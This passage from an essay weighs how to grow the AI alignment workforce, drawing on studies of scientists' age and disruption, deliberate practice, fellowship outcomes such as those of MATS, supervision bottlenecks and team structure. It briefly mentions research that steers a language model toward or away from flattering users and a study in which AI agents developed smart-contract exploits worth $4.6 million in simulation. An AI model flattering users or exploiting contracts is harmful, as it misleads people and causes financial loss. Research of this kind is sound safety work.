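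Their example is *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the type of neural network behind today's language models. It discusses an older type of network, long short-term memory, together with many papers that developed it, so the citation for long short-term memory counts as foundational. It cites layer normalisation only in passing, without related papers, because the technique was simply part of the design.

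About 74% of the citations that the disruption index treats as disruptive were of this last kind. A paper introducing the CRISPR gene-editing method and a paper on software for analysing microscope images can both score very high on the index, although only the first changed how biologists think about a subject. Fang and Evans's measure of foundational work was also better than the disruption index at identifying papers that had won Nobel Prizes.

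They found that generalising work falls strongly with academic age, while foundational work rises slightly. If that is right, young scientists look disruptive in large part because other people find their work useful as a component. Alignment needs plenty of this work, though it is less glamorous than overthrowing a theory. A 23-year-old who releases good software for examining the inside of a model may save hundreds of people weeks of work.

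A paper can displace earlier work and then be displaced just as quickly. In *Scientists disrupt less but more persistently with career aging*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for papers that were both in the top 5% for displacing the work they cited and among the 5% least displaced by later work. In a sample of 206,130 scientists with careers of more than forty years, the chance that a paper met both conditions rose from about 1% at the start of a career to about 2.2% by the fortieth year.

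Older scientists overturn existing ideas less often, but the ideas they introduce last longer. Deng and colleagues think experience is the reason, and scientists who had published more did produce more of these lasting papers than others at the same career stage. Reputation could also explain the pattern. Among papers with similar disruption scores, those by senior scientists drew more citations, social media attention and grants, so colleagues may keep building on them partly because the author is famous.

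Computer science and mathematics were exceptions, in that a researcher's chance of producing a lasting disruptive paper fell over their career. Deng and colleagues suggest that breakthroughs in these fields depend more on individual insight and less on experience, resources or reputation. Alignment is closer to these two fields than to medicine or chemistry, so the results that are more encouraging for older scientists may not apply to it.

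### Older researchers who keep changing fields

Age matters less for some scientists than for others. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) compared generalists, who keep entering new fields, with specialists, who stay in the field where they started. Lin and Wu also worked on the *Science* study.

Counting the fields in which a scientist has published would be unfair to younger people, who have had less time to move. Lin and colleagues therefore measured how quickly the number of fields grows as the number of papers grows:

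$$F\sim N^{\beta}$$

$F$ is the number of fields and $N$ is the number of papers. A high $\beta$ means the scientist keeps moving into new fields. Herbert Simon, who worked on economics, psychology, computer science and philosophy, had a $\beta$ of 0.72, while the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi had a $\beta$ of 0.23. If we ignore the constant in the relationship, someone like Simon would have worked in about 28 fields after 100 papers, and someone like Abbiendi in about three.

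Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least forty years, the chance of writing a paper in the top 5% for disruption fell with age for everyone. But the quarter with the highest $\beta$ had a higher chance throughout their careers. Late in their careers, these generalists were about as likely to write such a paper as specialists were at the start of theirs.

Lin and colleagues argue that moving between fields keeps people from getting too attached to what they learned in training, and generalists relied less on papers from early in their careers. Knowing about many fields was apparently not enough, because papers that cited more fields tended to be less disruptive. Lin and colleagues also found that generalists publish fewer papers and have become rarer in all ten disciplines they examined. Scientists tend to be generalists or specialists like their supervisors, so a field full of specialists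 may keep producing more of them.

If this is right, it is a good argument for recruiting people who switch fields, and for preferring a 50-year-old who has already changed fields twice to one who never has. But the study uses the same disruption index. A paper that people in distant fields use as a tool will score well on the index, because they have no reason to cite its sources, and scientists who switch fields may well write more such papers. Generalists could therefore look more disruptive without overturning more ideas. The study's $\beta$ also describes a whole career, so a funder can estimate it for a 50-year-old but not for a 22-year-old.

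### When a leading scientist dies

The success of outsiders after a star scientist dies suggests that leading researchers may also hold the young back. The economist Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues compared the subfields of nearly 500 star life scientists who died before the end of their careers with those of similar scientists who kept working. Cui and colleagues summarise the result as a systematic boost to innovation in the subfields that lost a star.

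A scientist's early death is a better test than retirement would be, because scientists choose when to retire and may do so when few new ideas are left in their field. An early death usually has nothing to do with the state of the field.

The study is more about who gets a chance than about age. The newcomers were outsiders, who can be 30 or 60, and they could presumably have done the work all along. The stars could also have kept people away while still at their best. People may have stayed away because a star was so good that competing looked pointless, or because the star's friends reviewed the papers and grants.

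A few people in alignment have a lot of influence over which approaches get money and attention, though the field has no real equivalent of a star who sits on every grant panel. A funder could get some of the benefit that follows a star's death by, for instance, reserving some grants for proposals that the field's leading researchers consider misguided. Most of those proposals would probably fail, and the field's leaders would find it hard to tell which had succeeded because alignment has few decisive tests.

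### Which kind of work alignment is short of

People who think alignment is stuck on its central problem have good reason to want more disruptive work. If nobody has a method that would control an AI much more capable than its makers, refining the current methods may not be enough, and the field needs people willing to discard them. The growing demand for Connectors, who start new research programmes, suggests that many organisations also see a shortage of new directions. For disruptive work, the evidence on age favours young researchers, outsiders and older people who have changed fields before. The case is stronger because in computer science and mathematics even lasting breakthroughs became less likely as careers went on.

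Others could reply that the field already has more new ideas than it can test or connect. Safety papers are multiplying so fast that someone has to check which results hold for newer models, notice when two groups have described the same failure under different names, and work out what a finding about deception means for a monitoring method. Older scientists seem to be better at combining existing work, and their breakthroughs, though less frequent, last longer. A company about to release a model needs a safety method that will still work in a year, even if it is unoriginal.

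Combining and testing existing ideas is probably more urgent if only a few years remain, because new directions take time to produce results. Deng and colleagues found that Nobel laureates' first highly disruptive papers tended to appear about six years before the work that won them the prize. But it would be reckless to put all effort into existing ideas when they may all be inadequate. A few well-chosen projects in new directions would take few resources relative to their potential value.

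However, hiring young people won't produce disruptive work unless they also choose some of their own questions. The *Science* study recommends giving young scientists independent funding and letting more of them lead projects. Nanda's advice to rely on a mentor's judgement at first is almost the opposite. He is probably right about how to learn, and a fellow who takes a problem from a mentor is more likely to finish with a sound result. But that fellow is mostly carrying out an older person's idea, so such a programme may train people very well and still produce little of the disruptive work that made funders want young researchers.

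## What short training programmes achieve

Alignment fellowships usually last about three months and aim to make someone useful on a research project, normally with an experienced person choosing or shaping the problem. The best-known estimate of how long it takes to become an expert is ten years, but it describes people who reached the top of chess, music and similar fields, a higher level of skill than fellowships aim for.

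### Where the ten-year estimate comes from

*The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer, 1993) made the ten-year estimate famous, but it began with chess. In 1973 Herbert Simon and William Chase observed that nobody had become a grandmaster with less than about a decade of intense preparation. Ericsson and colleagues knew of only a few exceptions, such as Bobby Fischer, who took about nine years. Composers took even longer, averaging about 20 years from starting to study music to writing their first outstanding piece.

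For scientists, Ericsson and colleagues' evidence for ten years of preparation is a 1936 study of the 120 most important scientists of the nineteenth century, who on average published their first work at 25.2 and their greatest at 35.4. This gap is weak evidence of how long scientists need to train, because a gap like it would appear even if they learned nothing after their first paper. If each paper is equally likely to be the best, as Sinatra and colleagues found for physicists, a scientist who publishes at a steady rate from 25 to 55 and never improves will publish their best paper at 40 on average.

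Ericsson and colleagues argued that people improve mainly through deliberate practice, so ten years of just any experience would not be enough. Deliberate practice consists of activities that someone, usually a teacher, has designed to improve a particular skill. The task has to suit what the learner already knows, and the learner gets immediate feedback and then repeats it. A batter may face only one or two pitches that test a particular weakness in a three-hour baseball game, but can get several hundred attempts at such pitches in three hours of practice with a dedicated pitcher.

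Ordinary work is poor practice by this standard, because mistakes have consequences and people stick to methods they trust. Typesetters with around ten years of experience improved their performance by 58% to 97% in 20 weeks after their employer began paying a bonus for improvement. They had evidently stopped learning long before. A well-designed programme might therefore teach much more in a few months than a job would.

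Ericsson and colleagues also claimed that differences in practice largely explain why some people perform better than others, even among the elite. That claim has held up poorly. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) describes an analysis of 88 studies in which practice explained 14% of the variation in performance. The share was 24% for games, 23% for music and 20% for sports, but only 5% for education and 1% for professions. Members of a chess club in Buenos Aires reported needing from 3,016 to 23,608 hours of practice to become masters, so an average is a very poor guide to how long a particular learner will need.

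These percentages describe differences between people, not how much one person gains from training. Everyone in a professional orchestra has practised for years, so hours of practice may not explain who plays best, even though none of them could play without it.

Ericsson objected that the analysis had counted too many activities as deliberate practice, and he rejected 87 of the 88 studies. He and Kyle Harwell argued this at length in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*. When they kept only the studies that met stricter criteria, practice explained more than half of the variation after correcting for measurement error, according to *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*. Hambrick and colleagues reply that Ericsson had previously cited several of the rejected studies, including some of his own, as support for his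 theory. Their reply makes the stricter result hard to trust.

The case for a fellowship doesn't depend on which side is right. Both accept that training can greatly improve a person's performance, and neither has evidence that ten years is a minimum for useful research. The 1% figure for professions is more worrying, since research is more like a profession than chess. It may mean that practice matters little in professions, or that professionals rarely get the kind of practice Ericsson had in mind.

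### What a person can learn in a few months

Programming comes close to meeting Ericsson's conditions because the feedback is quick. The same is true of using research tools, running a standard experiment and plotting the results. Feedback on writing is slower, but a mentor can mark up a draft within days, and the learner can revise it the same week.

Good teaching speeds up learning. Ericsson and colleagues cite education research in which the average student with a personal tutor did better than 98% of students in an ordinary class. Tutored students' results also depended much less on their earlier achievement. But these were school-style courses with known answers, and a research mentor often doesn't know the answer either.

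Research judgement is much harder to practise, and a 12-week fellowship may end before fellows find out whether even one whole project worked. Nanda's one- and two-week sprints would give them six to twelve smaller results to learn from in the same period. Fellows can learn from a sprint to notice when an experiment isn't working, but not to judge whether a line of research will still matter in two years.

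Learners can use the results of other people's research. They can read the plan of a finished experiment, predict the result and then check their prediction. They can also watch the other fellows' projects succeed and fail, which gives them dozens of cases instead of one. In the 2024 MATS alumni survey, 82% of respondents called their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant portion of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. One former fellow valued "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers" above everything else.

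Fellows do feel that their judgement improves. Those who attended MATS in the winter of 2023–24 rated their gain in research taste at 1.35 points out of ten on average, almost as much as their gain in technical depth, at 1.53. It would be surprising if ten weeks really improved both by similar amounts. Self-ratings are a particularly bad measure here, given Nanda's warning about overconfident novices.

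People who switch fields may gain more than students from a short course, since they often have judgement already and lack only the tools. Life scientists use workshops and bootcamps to learn new tools. *An international consensus on effective, inclusive, and career-spanning short-format training* reports that the number of publications mentioning machine learning in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, grew from 1,487 in 2012 to 30,684 in 2022. Few working biologists could go back to university to catch up, but many can find time for a short course.

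### How MATS works

More has been published about MATS than about any other alignment fellowship. Applicants fill in a general form and then apply to work with a particular mentor. Each mentor judges these applications independently, mainly on relevant research experience and answers to the mentor's own questions, some of which are hard. Kidd put the acceptance rate at about 15% and said that many people MATS rejects are very proficient researchers or engineers. In the winter of 2023–24, the rate ranged from 2.6% to 33% across mentors.

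Successful applicants then do research full-time in Berkeley or London. MATS gave the programme's length as 12 weeks on its website in August 2026, but as ten weeks in its call for applications for autumn 2026. Fellows receive a stipend, housing, meals and money for computing. Some mentors assign a project, and others help the fellow to shape one. In the winter of 2023–24, the median fellow got about two hours of a mentor's time a week, or some 20 hours over the whole programme.

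A research manager does much of the remaining supervision, helping the fellow define the project, checking progress and dealing with obstacles such as a shortage of computing power or a misunderstanding with the mentor. According to MATS's call for applications for summer 2026, about 75% of fellows continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months. The usual route therefore takes 9 to 15 months, several times the advertised length.

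Fellows seem to need the longer period. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied for the extension in 2024. Nearly all of them told MATS that they had only begun to build momentum in the first ten weeks and were far from publishable results. They struggled mostly with research methods and the details of machine learning, and much less with basic programming.

Undergraduate research training shows a similar pattern. In *How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program*, students in a two-year programme had better research skills and more publications than students in an intensive one-year version. The two groups did not differ in grades, awards or entry to graduate school. The extra publications are to be expected, since the two-year students had twice the time. An evaluator who looked only at where the students went next would have missed the differences in both publications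 and research skills.

Neel Nanda adds another round of selection to his part of MATS. Candidates first go through an exploration phase, in which he teaches them and watches them work on a short project, and most do not advance. In the winter of 2023–24, he admitted 30 people to this phase and kept 10. He reports in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* that all of his recent fellows who advanced have published their work at a top machine-learning conference as joint first authors. This is an impressive record for a few months' work, but these fellows had already shown him over several weeks that they could do research.

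### What fellows went on to do

In early to mid 2024, MATS asked everyone from its first four programmes about their careers, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. About 68% had published alignment research since joining, most commonly as a post on LessWrong.

The 78% figure is uncertain because only 46% of alumni answered the survey. The 72 replies imply about 157 alumni, and 78% of 72 is 56 people. The true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply worked on it, to 90%, if all of them did. People with good news to report are probably more willing to answer, so the true share is likely somewhat below 78%.

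For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, Chris Clay looked up more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, and found that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. This is a useful check on survey results because it doesn't depend on who responded. However, he worked quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counted as AI safety, and he calls the result directional. More than 10% of the people he looked up had done another fellowship afterwards, which suggests that one was not enough for them or that they couldn't find a job.

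About five months after the 2024 extension ended, MATS reached 18 of the 36 fellows. Of these, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but this included many independent researchers and PhD students. Three of the 18 were unemployed. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company's safety team, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. The sample is tiny, and AI companies have hired many more safety researchers since then.

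By August 2026, MATS had trained 527 researchers, who had written more than 200 papers, and it reported that 80% of alumni were working in alignment, transparency or security. Other programmes publish similar figures with much less evidence to support them. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) compared the public claims of 17 programmes. The table shows some of these claims beside the MATS figures.

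| Programme | Share of alumni | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 | 78% working on alignment | 72 survey replies, 46% response rate |
| MATS, 2026 | 80% working in alignment, transparency or security | Website, with no method given |
| LASR Labs | 90% have gone on to AI safety or security | Recruitment posts only |
| Talos Fellowship | 70% | 58 of 83 alumni, in a donation appeal |
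| BlueDot Impact | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months | No definition, sample size or method |

These numbers don't give a fair ranking of the programmes. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time for research, while BlueDot Impact runs courses for a much wider public. The category "has gone on to work in AI safety" also includes someone who left after six months.

Anthropic runs its own fellowship, Anthropic Fellows, in which newcomers do research with the company's staff. It has an advantage over MATS because Anthropic can offer fellows jobs after watching them work for months, so the fellowship is partly a long job interview. If many fellows join Anthropic afterwards, this would show that the company is good at choosing them, but not necessarily that it taught them much. Thomas-Walters found no published comparison with rejected applicants for Anthropic Fellows either.

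### Papers by fellows

Career figures don't show whether fellows did important work, but citations to their papers give some indication. By the start of 2026, their 150 or so papers had more than 7,400 citations, and 37 of the papers had at least 37 each. These are good numbers for new researchers, though they also reflect how fast the field has grown and how well known the mentors are.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) is probably the most influential. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Hoagy Cunningham and his co-authors trained a second network to express the model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a much longer list. The items were easier to interpret than those produced by other methods, and the team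 could identify which of them caused the model's behaviour on a simple language task.

Many researchers adopted the technique. However, Lee Sharkey, the paper's senior author, had already published early results with it in December 2022, and a team at Anthropic published a larger study using the same approach within weeks of the fellows' paper. The fellows did excellent work, but an experienced researcher had helped choose the direction, and the field would have had the method soon anyway.

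Nina Panickssery, a fellow in summer 2023, led a paper on steering the language model Llama 2. Her team gave the model pairs of examples, one showing a behaviour such as flattering the user and one not, and measured the average difference in its internal activity. They could make the behaviour more or less common by adding or subtracting that difference while the model ran. The paper won an award at a leading language-processing conference in 2024, and Panickssery now works at Anthropic.

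A joint project by MATS and Anthropic Fellows tested whether AI agents could steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Winnie Xiao and her colleagues collected 405 contracts that criminals had exploited between 2020 and 2025. On the contracts attacked after the models' training data ended, three models developed exploits worth $4.6 million in simulation. This is more security research than alignment research, but beginners can do very well on projects like this, which are clearly defined and quick to check.

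These papers show that people can do valuable research during a fellowship or soon afterwards. But they are the best examples from several hundred fellows, and nobody knows how many of the others produced something that changed what researchers do.

### Selection or training

A programme that admits the best 15% of its applicants will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. Measuring what the training adds requires knowing what the same people would have done without it.

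None of the 17 programmes that Thomas-Walters examined had published any comparison group. Programmes that discuss what would have happened without them rely on participants' own opinions. In the 2024 MATS survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This combined figure is hard to interpret because "possibly" could mean a one-in-ten chance. But only 10% said the programme had brought their publication forward by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and 8% said it had made the work much better.

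Thomas-Walters also points out that 30% of alumni said they would have come without a stipend. People that determined might well have entered the field another way. But being willing to work unpaid for ten weeks doesn't give someone a mentor or colleagues. Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, is sure it would not exist without MATS, because its founders got to know and trust each other there. This is only one person's opinion, but he describes a specific way the programme made a difference.

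If a former fellow gets a research job that would otherwise have gone to someone just as good, the fellow's career has changed, but the field has gained nothing from the hire. This is more likely when there are many qualified juniors for each job, as there seem to be now. The programme may still have saved the employer weeks of searching and interviewing, which is a real benefit, though not a form of training.

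Kidd replied that the main goal of MATS is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, whether or not they would have got there eventually. If timelines are short, that is a reasonable goal, because arriving a year earlier could account for a large part of a career's total value. But if the goal is speed, the survey answers on speed matter more than the 80% on the website, and most respondents did not report that MATS sped up their publications by even a month.

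Programmes may also be choosing the wrong people. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings typically shifted by more than a point out of ten. The researcher had initially judged one of the two who did best "somewhat above average" and the other "below average".

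Research on talent in other fields suggests that a programme that takes only the strongest applicants at 22 will miss many of the people who would have been strongest at 40. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) found in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* that nearly 90% of the world's top ten youth chess players are not among the later adult top ten. Most Nobel laureates performed worse than many of their peers early on. Early promise is still informative, because if even one in ten of the best young players reaches the adult top ten, their odds are thousands of times better than an ordinary player's.

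### Following the people who just missed out

Thomas-Walters proposes a study that programmes could do with records they already have. Applicants who barely got in and those who barely missed are probably about equally able, since scores are so unreliable. If the first group does much better afterwards, the programme is the likely reason. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design, because they look for a sudden jump in outcomes at the cut-off score. Researchers could find most of the outcomes on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, but they would need a legal basis for using the applications.

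The main difficulty is getting enough people. Suppose 80% of those just above the cut-off work in AI safety 18 months later, compared with 65% of those just below. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error on that 15-point gap would be about 17 points, so the gap could easily be chance. With 200 in each group, it would be about 9 points. Programmes would therefore have to pool their records. MATS has a further problem because each mentor chooses separately. This creates many cut-offs, and someone who narrowly misses with one mentor may get in with another.

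Several people would prefer a lottery among the best applicants, which would give clearer results. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who want to choose their own fellows, that one weaker cohort could do lasting harm if only a few years remain, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These objections are fair, but they hardly apply to studying past applicants, which would not change who gets in or take up mentors' time.

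A more serious criticism came from someone who has selected participants for ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses. In their experience, the top three people in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. A comparison at the cut-off would measure the programme's effect on the fifteenth person but miss its effect on the top three. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. This is plausible if success means getting a job, but less plausible if it means founding an organisation with people they met on the programme. The study would be good evidence on whether to admit 70 people instead of 60, but weaker evidence on whether to run the programme at all.

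Thijs Bol and two colleagues (2018) compared early-career scientists who narrowly won a Dutch research grant with those who narrowly missed it. The winners received more than twice as much funding over the next eight years, partly because the losers stopped applying. Selection can therefore change a career, even when the two groups started out almost equal.

In a 2019 study, Benjamin Jones and two colleagues compared scientists who narrowly won NIH grants with those who narrowly missed them. Losing made scientists more likely to disappear from the NIH system, but those who carried on later wrote more highly cited papers than the narrow winners did. The departure of weaker scientists did not seem to explain all of the difference. These results are a reason to be cautious about using jobs as the measure of a programme's success. A near-miss study of alignment fellowships would need to measure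 both who stays in the field and the quality of the best papers, because winning a place might improve the first and harm the second.

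## How many experienced supervisors a young workforce needs, and how teams should be built

Most people who have just finished a fellowship can run experiments but still need someone experienced to tell them whether they are running the right ones and when to stop. The number of young people the alignment field can use therefore depends on how many supervisors it has and how many juniors each can guide. It also depends on how teams divide the work, because a junior who handles one part of a project needs less help than one who handles all of it.

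### How strong the evidence of a shortage is

The main evidence comes from 23 interviews that MATS held in late 2025, mostly with founders and people who lead teams or programmes. To find people who need little oversight, organisations give most weight to a recommendation from a trusted colleague who has worked with the candidate. Some interviewees added that a three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether a fellow can work independently or only does well under close supervision.

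MATS chose which organisations to interview and describes its findings as impressions rather than measurements. The interviews don't show how many juniors a supervisor can guide, or how many more people organisations would hire if they had more supervisors. Some larger organisations had room for more staff but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount rules, so supervision isn't always the limit. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also finds a shortage of senior people, but it relies heavily on material from MATS and Ryan Kidd, so it adds little independent confirmation.

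*AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, a post announcing a new programme for managers and organisers, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. The estimate covers 20 fellowships and is projected from actual numbers up to late 2024, using both public and private information. It probably counts some people twice, because a common route into research is to do SPAR and then MATS, which are both among the 20. Some of the fellowships also train people for policy work, so the number of new technical researchers is smaller than the estimate, though nobody has published how much smaller.

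Many people appear willing to mentor, so the shortage may be of people whom experts would trust to do it well. For its winter 2024–25 programme, MATS received applications from 87 would-be mentors, who together asked for 223 fellows. MATS expected to take 80. Twelve advisers rated the applicants out of ten, and MATS accepted those who scored at least seven and some who scored between five and seven. It ended up with 38 mentors and 77 fellows. Another 115 people applied to mentor the following summer.

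Mentoring a fellow is also a much smaller commitment than managing an employee. Suppose 2,250 people a year complete 12-week fellowships, spread evenly over the year. About 520 of them would be in a fellowship at any one time. If each mentor took two fellows, the programs would need about 260 mentors for a few hours a week. If employers then hired all 2,250 and assigned two to each supervisor, they would need about 1,100 supervisors all year round, nearly twice the number of people who worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. The field could easily have enough mentors for its fellowships but far too few supervisors for the jobs that follow.

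### An illustration of how supervision limits growth

In a hypothetical field of 600 people, 200 supervisors each guide two juniors. Juniors need four years of supervision, and 100 finish each year. Half of these become supervisors, and the other half become independent researchers who neither need guidance nor give it. Supervisors immediately fill every free place with a new junior, and nobody leaves the field.

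After one full training period of $T$ years, the number of supervisors is

$$S_T=S_0(1+pk)$$

where $S_0$ is the number of supervisors at the start, $k$ is the number of juniors each one guides, and $p$ is the share of juniors who go on to supervise. Here, that gives $200\times(1+0.5\times2)=400$ supervisors after four years.

The next table shows what happens if the field doubles its supervisors at the start, doubles the number of juniors each one guides, or halves the training time for juniors who start from then on. "Experienced people" means supervisors and independent researchers together.

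| Change at the start | Experienced people after 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years | Whole workforce after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 500 | 800 | 1,800 |
| Twice as many supervisors | 600 | 700 | 1,400 | 3,200 |
| Twice as many juniors per supervisor | 400 | 500 | 1,300 | 4,300 |
| Half the training time | 400 | 700 | 1,600 | 3,400 |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. The assumed size of the field is close to the real figure for technical AI safety, and two juniors per supervisor is close to the MATS average, but the four years and the one-half are guesses. It also assumes that there is always enough money to hire and a good candidate for each place.

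Bringing in more supervisors is the only change that increases the number of experienced people in the first two years. Shortening training yields as many experienced people by the third year and more by the fifth. Giving each supervisor more juniors produces the largest workforce, but 3,000 of its 4,300 members are still in training after five years.

That last option also looks much worse if busy supervisors teach less well. If each supervisor guided four juniors and only a quarter of those juniors became supervisors, the field would have 450 supervisors after five years, compared with 500 if it had changed nothing.

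Halving the training time helps most within five years, but it may be impossible if research judgement takes years to develop. Recruiting supervisors from other fields is less risky. Even if they spent a year learning about alignment before taking on juniors, the five-year totals would be the same, because their first juniors would finish just in time. Finding 200 suitable people would be difficult, since that is a third of the whole field's size at the start.

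### What a team can cover that one person cannot

People can each train for less time if they work in a team and divide the required skills among them. Testing whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus takes knowledge of virology, skill at getting the best performance out of a model, and enough statistics to interpret the results. If each of these takes three years to learn, one person needs nine years to learn them all, but a team of three who learn one each will be ready in three years. The inventors Jones studied did the same when they specialised more and worked in larger teams.

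Dividing work among more people makes it harder to keep everyone informed, because a team of three has three pairs of people but a team of ten has 45. Mistakes also occur where one person's part meets another's. In a team testing whether a model is dangerous, for example, a virologist might write questions whose answers are widely available online, and an engineer might not realise that this makes them a poor test. Someone has to understand each part well enough to notice such mistakes. In a young team that person is usually the supervisor, so specialised teams still need experienced supervisors.

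### Small teams and large teams

If each team needs an experienced leader, a field short of leaders might prefer a few large teams to many small ones. The best-known argument against this comes from *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019), which analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. Large teams tended to develop recent, popular ideas, while small teams drew on older, less popular ones and scored higher on the disruption index. Most of the difference remained when the paper compared the same people working in teams of different sizes.

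Other researchers have disputed this result. Alexander Petersen and two colleagues counted only citations from a paper's first five years and found that larger teams were slightly more disruptive, after controlling for how many references a paper has and how often it is cited. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reproduced that finding but showed that the small-team advantage returned when they counted citations over ten years or more. They think small teams' papers take longer to get noticed.

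Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to resolve whether small teams have an advantage by running many equally defensible statistical models instead of choosing one. They still found the advantage, but it was so small that they doubted it had much practical importance.

In October 2026, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) gave a strong reply to the defence of the original result. It studied 47 million papers and concluded that the small-team advantage comes mostly from how the disruption index is calculated. Large teams cite more references, and the longer a paper's reference list, the more likely it is that a later author who cites the paper will also cite something on the list. This lowers the paper's score even if it changed the field. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from the larger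 teams' papers until their lists were about as long as those of single authors, larger teams scored higher, even with citations counted over 20 or 30 years.

They also proposed a new index, which applies the old formula to one reference at a time and averages the results. The average score on this index rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested it on six lists of recognised breakthroughs, including papers that won Nobel Prizes. The new index ranked a randomly chosen breakthrough above an ordinary paper 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the list, compared with 26% to 79% for the old index.

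But the new index may partly measure popularity. Suppose that, among later papers citing a paper or one of its references, 90 cite only the paper, 10 cite both, and 90 cite only the reference. The paper's score for that reference is $(90-10)/190$, or about 0.42. If ten times as many papers cited the paper, 900 without the reference and 100 with it, the score would rise to about 0.73, even though the share also citing the reference would still be 10%. Famous papers and papers by large teams both tend to be cited often, so both could score higher for that reason. Huang and Xie don't claim that adding people to a team makes it more disruptive.

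Team size seems a poor guide to how original a team's work will be. A better reason to fund several separate teams is that they can try different approaches. Evans told UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* that funders should back "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts" and expect most of them to fail. That seems right for the search for new directions in alignment, where a few people's opinions carry a lot of weight. However, splitting thirty people into ten teams instead of three means finding ten leaders who can choose a good problem, rather than three.

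### Who leads within a team

How widely a team shares leadership may matter more than its size. In *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) used 89,575 statements in which authors reported who did what on a paper. They counted as leaders the people who conceived, designed, supervised or wrote up the research, and as support those who only collected data, ran analyses or gave comments. The lead ratio is the number of leaders divided by team size. A team of six with two leaders has a ratio of 0.33 and is called "tall", while one with five leaders has a ratio of 0.83 and is called "flat".

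They then trained a program to estimate the ratio for 16.4 million papers without such statements. Flat teams were more likely to produce novel combinations of ideas. Their papers drew fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty. Leaders published more in tall teams, while people in support roles published more in flat ones. The pattern held when the same person moved between teams, and after adjusting for team size.

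The supplement *Quantifying hierarchy in scientific teams* (2022) suggests that giving a supporting member a leading role may increase novelty more than changing the size of the team. If true, this would be useful for alignment, because changing roles costs much less than hiring.

Xu and colleagues say they can't tell what causes the pattern. A routine project that needs a lot of data will also need many people to collect it, so the kind of project may determine the shape of the team. The program's estimates were also only moderately accurate, as the predicted and reported ratios had a correlation of 0.66. And the result depends on what counts as leading. *Not Just Large* (2026), which compares team hierarchies in different countries, cites research that identified leaders mainly by who conceived and designed the work. By that measure, flatter teams may be less disruptive.

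The findings about supporting members are still a warning against stretching scarce supervisors by having one senior person make all the decisions while many juniors carry them out. In the illustration above, this raises the number of juniors per supervisor but probably lowers the share who learn to supervise, and the field could end up with fewer supervisors than if it had done nothing. A compromise is to let each junior design one part of a project and defend the design before the team spends weeks on it. The discussion takes an hour of the supervisor's time, but the junior gets practice at making the decision.

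### Learning from a leading scientist

Nobel laureates have often taught other laureates. *The Nobel Family* (2023) traced the academic ancestry of prizewinners and found 360 pairs in which a professor and a student both won. This could be because great scientists teach unusually well or because they attract the best students.

Both probably happen. *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships* describes the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates, in which she found that most had chosen their mentors carefully. Many had worked under a laureate, usually before either of them had won the prize. These students had recognised good scientists without a prize to guide them, which suggests that they already had some judgement.

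A larger study tried to separate teaching from selection. As Chemistry World reported, it covered nearly 40,000 scientists and compared mentors with similar records and reputations whose students showed similar promise. According to *Mentorship, memory, and honor*, students of the mentors who later won prizes were two to four times as likely as others to win prizes themselves, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars of their field. Some selection probably remains, because matching on records can't capture everything a good student notices about a mentor, but a difference that large is hard to explain by selection alone. Prizewinning mentors can also nominate their former students for prizes.

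There is less evidence that these students succeed at a younger age. *Characteristics and structural imbalances of biomedical academicians in China* covers 284 members of China's national academies. Those whose supervisor was also a member were elected at age 56.2 on average, compared with 58.2 for the rest. The difference is small, and election often comes decades after the discovery. It may only mean that influential supervisors help their students get elected sooner.

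The most successful students tend to work on different topics from their mentors, according to *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*. Perhaps they learn from their mentors how to choose and test ideas, and then apply that skill to other topics. If so, a senior researcher from another field could teach much of this skill to a young alignment researcher, as long as somebody else could explain which alignment problems matter.

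### Young staff under experienced leaders at Los Alamos

People often cite Los Alamos, the secret New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, as an example of what young scientists can do quickly. Its wartime scientists were 29 on average, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*. Forty-five years later, the laboratory's staff were 44 on average.

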